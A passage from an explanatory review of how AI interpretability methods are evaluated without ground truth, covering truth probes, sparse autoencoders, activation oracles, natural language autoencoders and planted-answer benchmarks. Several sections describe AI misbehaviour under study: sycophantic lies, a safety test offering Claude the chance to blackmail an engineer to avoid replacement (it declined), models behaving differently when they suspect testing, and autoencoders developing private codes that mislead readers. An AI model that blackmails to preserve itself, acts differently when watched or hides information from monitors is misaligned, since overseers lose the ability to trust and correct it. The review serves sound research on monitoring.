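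The next test used public statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing, every method mostly gave its political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method still matched political leaning better than accuracy, except those that combined many principal components into a joint score. In a similar test on comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked whether the comment was sexually explicit.

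So a clear question isn't enough to direct these methods to the right feature. Someone who applied one of them to political claims without knowing which were true might get a list of "true" statements that mostly came from one political side.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about what a government ought to do, which have no factual answer. A good method would give the solutions high or low scores and the opinions middling ones. To test this, they calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths. A share of about half would mean that scores varied as much for opinions as for maths. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, so even those that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones gave opinions scores about as extreme as they gave maths.

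A model's confidence is easier to calibrate when correct answers are available. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a language model's verdict on other models' answers was right. They measured the largest accumulated mismatch between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. On tasks with objective answers, the probe for Llama 70B scored 0.017, against 0.135 for the model's stated confidence. On one easier set that the probe had not trained on, the probe's confidence was too low, and it scored worse than the stated confidence, at 0.065 against 0.035. Researchers could find this weakness only because they had correct answers for that set too.

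### Silent failure

When a label-free method goes wrong on questions nobody can answer, the failure may go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure. People notice when a classifier of cat photographs goes wrong because they can see the cats, but here they have no such check. A probe that has learned political leaning can have the same loss as one that has learned the truth. Its answers are just as consistent, and its scores may be just as confident, so the measures its users would normally check don't reveal the error.

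Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method has learned the wrong feature, it will miss offences and report that the systems are obeying the law. People can't check these reports, because they are relying on the method to find offences they can't detect themselves. They may only discover the failure when it causes serious harm.

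Training several probes can reveal a problem without labels, because the probes may disagree. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, some runs of contrast-consistent search learned Alice's opinion and others didn't. But agreement between probes doesn't show that they are right. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion outright, the runs consistently learned it, and methods built on different principles made the same mistake.

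Researchers can also add a distraction on purpose, such as a character's opinion, and see whether the answers change. Farquhar and colleagues recommend such checks. These checks can only expose a method that follows a distraction someone has thought of. A method that scores well on questions with known answers may also still fail on questions with unknown answers, because the two sets may differ in the way that causes the failure. Canavan and colleagues apply this warning to their own tests as well.

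The same problem affects the research itself. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true", and chose the layer at which contrast-consistent search did best on the original maths problems. No one could use correct answers to decide which end means "true" for questions without known answers, so their results for label-free probes may be somewhat optimistic.

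The tests have other limits. Canavan and colleagues left out methods that retrain the model, including the full version of internal coherence maximisation. They describe some of their datasets as unrealistic, especially the mixture of maths and political opinions, which some methods could separate just by recognising each example's source. They also didn't consider an AI system that deliberately interferes with attempts to read its knowledge. They tried two remedies, which were to combine many probes and to train on easy labelled questions together with hard unlabelled ones. These helped in some cases but not reliably.

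### From easy questions to hard ones

The best argument for easy-to-hard transfer comes from another of Canavan and colleagues' tests, in which methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. In practice, nearly all the available examples would be safe, so they trained the label-free methods on sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. None of these methods scored above 0.75. A probe trained on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. The shortage of malicious examples couldn't affect this probe because it was not trained on the computer commands.

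Surprisingly, number comparisons help to detect malicious commands, which suggests that the model represents truth in a similar way across very different subjects. But the effect seems to depend on the model. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same probe scored only 0.67, although contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 when half of its training examples were malicious. Mallen and colleagues also found that transfer to Bob's hard questions improved with more capable models, which is encouraging for efforts to read the knowledge of systems stronger than people.

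Labels on easy questions can rule out a feature only if the feature disagrees with some of them. Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so training on them neither rewards nor penalises a probe that also responds to politics. This may be why easy-to-hard transfer, like almost every other method, failed on the political statements. A better training set would include easy political claims from both sides, but whoever builds it would have to suspect in advance that the probe might respond to politics.

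More recent work finds that truth probes trained with labels transfer in some cases but not others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. When "not" was added to the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly all of them backwards, a failure that testing only on plain statements would have missed. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

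*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. A probe trained on another unusual form of lying scored about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on different data might still find a general representation of truth, so poor transfer doesn't prove that the model lacks one. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), which reviews this research, also cites evidence that probes transfer weakly to new kinds of data and are sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. Researchers still disagree about whether one direction is enough to represent truth.

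The result on sycophancy matters most for the latent knowledge argument, because a sycophantic answer is a false one that a person would accept. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types of truth before the models were trained to be chat assistants. That training appears to move the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of ordinary falsehoods. A probe trained on plain facts may therefore be least reliable for sycophantic lies told by chat assistants, which are the models people talk to and the lies they are least likely to notice.

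Every experiment on easy-to-hard transfer also uses hard questions whose answers the researchers know. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use questions that defeat human experts, because they could not have scored the probes. Their hard questions involved larger numbers, less populous cities and texts that were difficult for a language model. People can look up which hemisphere an obscure town is in, and its obscurity does not make them believe the wrong answer. But when a program's flaw is well hidden, the concealment makes the program hard to judge and also makes people confident that it is safe.

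## Describing activations without labels: sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders (from 2023)

A truth probe gives one number for each statement, and it measures only a property that researchers chose in advance. Learning what else a model represents while it writes an answer requires a description of its activations. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such descriptions with autoencoders, networks that turn an input into a code and then rebuild the input from that code. Training an autoencoder on activations requires no concept labels or correct answers to the model's task, because the reconstruction can be checked against the original activation. It is much less clear whether a code that allows a good reconstruction also gives people an accurate description of what the activation represents.

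### Splitting an activation into features

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons in any one layer. The usual explanation, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that concepts overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the concepts. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of only a few of them. According to Barez and colleagues, the idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of weights.

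The autoencoder first computes a strength for every feature, then adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here h is the activation, f is the list of strengths and ĥ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most features are off for any given input. W₂ contains one direction per feature, each with a length of 1. In a common version, training minimises the average of

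‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. With λ = 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the solution with a single feature.

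As Šekrst and Geld point out, nothing in this loss rewards features that mean something to people. A person or another model has to name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most and describing what they have in common. Researchers then score the name by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. This test cannot distinguish what the feature responds to from something that merely accompanies it. Automatic names also depend on rather subjective choices, such as the wording of the prompt and the examples shown to the naming model, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a post for Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their names.

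### Features against labelled methods

Where labels exist, researchers can check how well features detect the concepts they are named after. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AxBench* for two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each layer, they took the names of 500 features from a published sparse autoencoder and had another language model write texts that did or didn't contain each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

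They also tested steering by adding a concept's direction to the model's activations and checking whether its answer then involved the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2, giving a low rating to any answer that lost fluency or ignored the instruction.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
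| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | – |
| Feature chosen by its automatic name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The autoencoder learned useful features without labels, but the naming stage that followed worked less well. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to choose a feature, they could usually find one that detected the concept well. The feature named after the concept was often a different one. They attribute the poor score of features chosen by name partly to the automatic names, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

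The word-counting classifier never saw the model's activations and still scored 0.914. In Garg's terms this is the floor, and none of the methods scores far above it, so even the best detection scores are weak evidence of what the model represents. Steering is less open to this objection because it changes the model's behaviour. The linear probe steered worse than the features did, which is another case where a direction that detects a concept well isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

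In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features can steer nearly as well as LoRA, a retraining method that scored 0.615 in AxBench. But they selected and named the features with a supervised procedure, so this success also depended on labels. If labels for a concept exist, a simpler method will probably do as well. The main reason to use a sparse autoencoder is to find concepts nobody has labelled, and a benchmark made of labelled concepts can't measure how well it does that.

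### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Reading a list of features takes patience, and researchers would often prefer to ask a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. The question contains placeholder words. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v they want to ask about to the oracle's own activation r, scaled so that both have the same length:

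r′ = r + ‖r‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracle then produces an answer in ordinary language. Training it requires correct answers, so Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples in which they already knew what the text contained. Some activations came from conversations where the assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate, and the questions were about that behaviour. Others came from seven labelled datasets, with questions such as whether a film review was positive. In a third task, the oracle predicted up to 20 words or word fragments before or after the activation, which requires no labelling because the answer is in the text.

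Nobody can write the right answer to "What does the model suspect about this user?" for an ordinary conversation. Oracles therefore rely on a kind of easy-to-hard transfer, from questions about known content to those about unknown content. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the models only a name, so the answers were not in the text. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without the oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles clearly recovered some information, but most of their answers were wrong, and they had not learned to express doubt.

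The question can also influence the answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks a user is Russian, an oracle could guess "yes" because the question makes it seem likely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names.

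### From an activation to text and back

The main subject of that paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses English text as its code. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor, training minimises the average over many activations of

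‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The reconstructor can learn this directly, by adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because a sampled word, unlike a number, can't be adjusted slightly. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstruction.

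Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They show Claude short pieces of text and ask it to list the four or five features a language model would most likely be using to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the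 summaries. This already gives a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

So an NLA is label-free in roughly the same sense as a label-free concept bottleneck model. Nobody labels any concepts, but another model supplies the first descriptions. Claude writes the NLA's initial summaries without seeing the activations. It guesses from the text what a model reading it might be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

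### Known content and false claims

After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached a variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8. To test whether the descriptions had also become more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. In one, the model read about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marked the correct option or always marked a wrong one, and a grader had to tell from the description which it was. They also tested for content from the context of a conversation, such as a user's gender or occupation.

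Scores on all five tests improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. It did best of the three NLAs on four of the five tests, even though it explained the least variance. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on every test. The tests therefore show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that they contain anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

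The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentioned. Another model rated 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about a text's theme as supported by the text, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the writing got worse.

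Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and put little weight on single details. They trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because recurring claims were more often true. They check claims against the text where they can, and use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other methods. These rules are sensible, but the evidence for them comes entirely from claims about the text. It is unknown whether repetition is also a good sign for claims about the model's thinking, and neighbouring activations may be similar enough to produce the same mistake several times.

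One of their investigations shows how the rules can work in practice. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, and often before the prompt contained any real clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis, so it no longer depended on the descriptions.

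Editing a description is another way to check it. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme. This test requires no labels, but it works only when the description makes a claim that predicts a visible change in the model's output.

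### Starting from false descriptions

If a good reconstruction required true descriptions, an NLA that started with false ones would have to correct them to improve. Researchers later tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one NLA with ordinary summaries from Claude and another with summaries they had asked Claude to write so that every statement was false but related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. It counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text, a stricter standard than making sense to a reader.

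| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as the first, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Even with the ordinary start, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds while reconstruction improved, so good reconstruction doesn't establish that an NLA's claims are true.

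Training can remove some kinds of unwanted text. In another run, the researchers ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The statement disappeared from the descriptions less than an eighth of the way through training, because it was the same for every activation and so took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and when it does, training does not penalize it.

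Part of the explanation may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when everything else was false. The final paragraph, which is about that word, seems to matter most for reconstruction, and an NLA trained with only this paragraph reached 0.67. The false claims may also have been close enough to the subject to be informative. For example, when the text was about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude falsely said that it traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages.

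The experiment was limited to one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, while Anthropic used 100,000 for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims, although the two groups judged them differently. A larger NLA might correct a false start more thoroughly, but nobody has shown this. The comparison with Opus supports the main conclusion in one respect, because that NLA explained less of the variance (0.61) and still made more true claims.

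### Why reconstruction cannot certify the words

Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show how much a reader will learn from the descriptions. Suppose a verbaliser writes "dog" for every activation about cats and "cat" for every activation about dogs, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The pair rebuilds every activation as well as a pair that uses the words correctly, but anyone who reads the text gets the animals wrong. Any consistent swap of meanings leaves the score unchanged, because the score depends only on whether the reconstructor interprets the words the way the verbaliser uses them.

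Šekrst and Geld make a related argument about claims that are not in code. They imagine a description of an activation that occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. The score depends on how well the text identifies an activation, but the reader wants to know what the activation does.

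One reply is that true claims do seem to help reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld think one would expect this if claims help by being close to the subject, and true claims help more only because they are usually the closest. They also note that all the deleted claims were about the text.

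Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative. Reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, since his method also missed most cases in which he knew that the activation contained the topic. Still, reconstruction held up when he paraphrased the descriptions and collapsed when he masked the words that carried the subject matter, so the general subject seems to account for most of the score.

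Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content he knew exactly. In all five ordinary runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. That dependence largely disappeared when he substituted a separately trained reconstructor. The evidence from larger NLAs is more mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, which suggests that not much of the information was in a code. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in an NLA for Gemma 3 but not in one for Qwen2.5. Private codes are therefore possible, but they probably don't explain most of the false claims.

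### What a reader learns from the descriptions

One can also measure whether the text helps a reader answer questions whose answers are known, instead of scoring the reconstruction. For each model, Denamganaï wrote true accounts of about 90 conversations, then altered one or two claims to make false versions. A language model had to pick the true account after reading either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the descriptions gave 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3, while the conversations gave 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for telling which conversation an activation came from, so they conveyed its subject, but not enough to reject a false account of it.

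*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the activations contain information the model doesn't use well when asked directly, much as Burns and colleagues found with truth probes. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was far more accurate from the text than Qwen3-8B was from either source. For small models, having a stronger model read the text may therefore be more useful than an NLA, but there may be no stronger model available when the one being studied is the most capable of its time.

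With longer training, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the steps of a mathematical solution, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true ones during a short final stage. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors mainly by becoming vague. The judge could check only claims about the text and what was likely to follow. It neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's internal state, which are the claims people most need help checking.

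Questions about causes have so far been the hardest. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases of odd behaviour and ran experiments to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent then predicted the results of edits like this renaming, either from the conversation alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but it stated that one led to the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

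This test doesn't require people to judge the explanation, because running the edited prompt supplies the answer. It doesn't show whether the activations lack information about causes or the methods fail to extract it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations lack it, since their NLAs didn't get better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Denamganaï's results suggest that the methods fail to extract it, at least for two other models. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had changed the answer, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. The probe had the advantage of training labels, which came from running the model again without the hint.

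### Testing for a belief that nobody can observe

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could behave differently in real use. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and it declined without mentioning any suspicion. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can look up whether the model believed this, so there is no ground truth to compare the phrase with.

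Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the measurement indirectly. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response, had a language model check them for references to being tested, and marked the response as "aware" if any description contained one. Then they changed conditions that should make the suspected belief stronger or weaker.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the NLA indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding and for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell as they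 expected in all six test sets. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven test sets to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every set, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rare. With 50 descriptions per response, even a 1% false-alarm rate per description would mark about 40% of responses as aware, if the errors were independent. But counting a response as aware after a single reference is an arbitrary rule, so 26% doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested on a quarter of the problems. The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 points were near the passage where the model expressed it.

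The three comparisons make it likely that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, and that the NLA detects it. They are weaker evidence that this something is a belief. Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation representing artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to all three changes in the same way. For example, rewriting a chemistry question as a message from a student makes it less test-like, but also removes the multiple-choice format. A similar objection applies to steering, because the researchers obtained the direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. Adding that direction may put the idea of a test into the activations, and the verbaliser could then report it whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

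A better test could separate these explanations by using real requests that happen to look like benchmark questions, and tests that look natural except for one clue that only makes sense if the situation is staged. If the measure rose with the clue but not with the benchmark format, calling it suspicion would be more convincing. The researchers partly checked this by including real conversations about harmful subjects, which resemble many safety tests, and the measure stayed low for them too.

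Researchers could also ask the model whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might prompt the model to work out something it hadn't noticed, and that a deceptive model might lie. An NLA avoids both problems in principle, since it sees one activation at a time and has no incentive to hide what the model is hiding. But the verbaliser is itself a language model and can infer more than the activation contains. Researchers can easily follow the advice to confirm its claims by another method when the claim concerns a rhyme or a mistranslated training example. For a hidden aim, Šekrst and Geld observe that the only ground truth available is an aim that researchers have planted in a model.

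## Testing methods on models with a planted answer (from 2022)

When nobody knows what a network computes, researchers can test an interpretability method on another network that they have built or trained to have a particular property, and check whether the method finds that property. The summing model is the simplest example. Others are the game-playing agents with hint pixels and the language models that gave false answers for "Bob". Since 2022, researchers have developed more general ways to plant an answer, in networks closer to the ones people want to understand.

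Planting an answer in a model gives researchers ground truth about its computation, which they usually lack. They still have to show that the model has the planted property in the form they intended, and that a method's results on this model indicate how well the method works on ordinary networks.

### Compiling a program into a network

The surest way to know what a network computes is to derive its weights from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that, without any training, turns a short, readable program into weights for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

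One of their programs calculates, at each letter of a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to the current letter. In the compiled network, one layer of neurons computes the marks, and one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, computes the average. The network keeps 14 activations for each letter. Twelve describe the input, one holds only the mark, and one holds only the average. The network has a layer at each end that does nothing. An interpretability method should find the two working components, leave out the idle ones, and identify which activation holds which variable.

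Real networks are much messier than compiled ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that its variables never overlap. A method could do well just by looking for nonzero values. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the variables into fewer dimensions. This removed unneeded variables and made the less important ones overlap, but components that did nothing before compression still did nothing afterward.

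### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to work the same way as the compiled ones. They built on interchange intervention training, a 2022 method that swaps intermediate values between runs on different texts. For example, the program's answer at the second letter of "xa" is 1/2, but it changes to 0 if the program uses the marks from "aa". Researchers choose a component of the new network to hold the marks, copy its activations from one run to the other, and train the network to give the answer the program would give after the same swap.

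This doesn't guarantee that the network works like the program, because components with no assigned role can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped the activations of those components as well and penalised any change in the output. They trained each network until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on new inputs. Their benchmark contains 86 such networks, each with a known circuit (the components and connections that perform the task).

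The circuits are probably not perfectly known even here. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the intended circuit affected the output. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely accurate, but researchers widely regard zeroing as an unreliable test.

The benchmark can settle previously unclear comparisons. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, had earlier done about as well as Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. That comparison relied mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand. On 16 of the new networks, ACDC was clearly better, and a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had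 trained the networks to perfection. Some gradient-based methods may therefore have done badly because of how the researchers planted the answer.

Known circuits can also serve as training labels. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the circuits of 25 cases from an extended version of the benchmark and had it predict the circuits of 16 others. It identified the right connections with a median AUROC of 0.946. A method they adapted to run on each network separately, without any known circuits, scored 0.950, so the labels brought no clear advantage. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind because they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

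### Board games with a known state

Board games also provide known answers, because the rules determine what is on every square after any series of moves. A program can therefore label each position without error, even if nobody knows the best move. Researchers can train a network on lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board, then look for the board in its activations. They can score a probe by how many squares it classifies correctly, or a sparse autoencoder by how much of the board its features recover.

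Nobody planted a representation of the board in such a network, though. The rules determine the true state of the game, but not what the network represents or how. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites a 2023 study that found a non-linear representation of the board in an Othello network, along with a contrasting paper by Nanda and colleagues. Linear probes needed the labels "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, which shows that even perfect labels may not match how the network divides up the board.

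### When the mapping does the work

If a method may look for non-linear representations, someone has to decide how complicated they can be. This matters for swap tests, which many researchers use as evidence that an ordinary network follows a particular program. The variable they want to swap may not correspond to any single component, so they first learn an alignment map φ. It turns the activations h into a new list of equal length, and certain entries in that list stand for the program's variable. The swap is then

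h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with the chosen entries replaced by those of φ(h₂))

where h₁ and h₂ come from two different inputs, and φ⁻¹ turns the new list back into activations. Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the program's. The score is the share of swaps on new examples for which they do.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an unrestricted map φ can align any network with any program that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the program's answer after the swap, and select activations that make the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes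 the answer, a perfect score provides no information about the network.

Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. One task was completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The program checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. With a flexible map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in untrained language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress on the task.

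The flexible map failed on test sentences with names absent from its training data, which suggests that it had memorised the names. Testing maps on new names and on a random network is therefore sensible. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the representation is linear, but they know of no principled way to choose a map's complexity otherwise. A strict limit on complexity could miss real representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. It reports no known example of such a representation with a demonstrated causal role in a large language model.

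Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" and also records the subject's gender. Suppose two of its activations are (−1, 0) for "man" and (1, 0) for "woman". Nothing later in the network uses the first activation, and the network writes "are" if the second exceeds 0.5. A map can treat the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single variable. Copying that variable from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the network now writes "are". This makes the network appear to choose verbs by gender, although it never does.

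The same thing happened with a more plausible claim about the language model Llama 3.1 8B. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If the model does this too, replacing its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotating the activations was not enough to make such swaps work reliably, but rotating them and then applying a linear map to just two dimensions was. The researchers found that the map had joined two perpendicular directions, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changed the answer by ten.

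They then removed both dimensions from the model. Its accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it barely relied on them, although other parts of the network may have compensated. In CoinRun, by contrast, removing the direction for buzzsaws made the agent run into them. Passing a swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about a network's variables.

### A hidden aim

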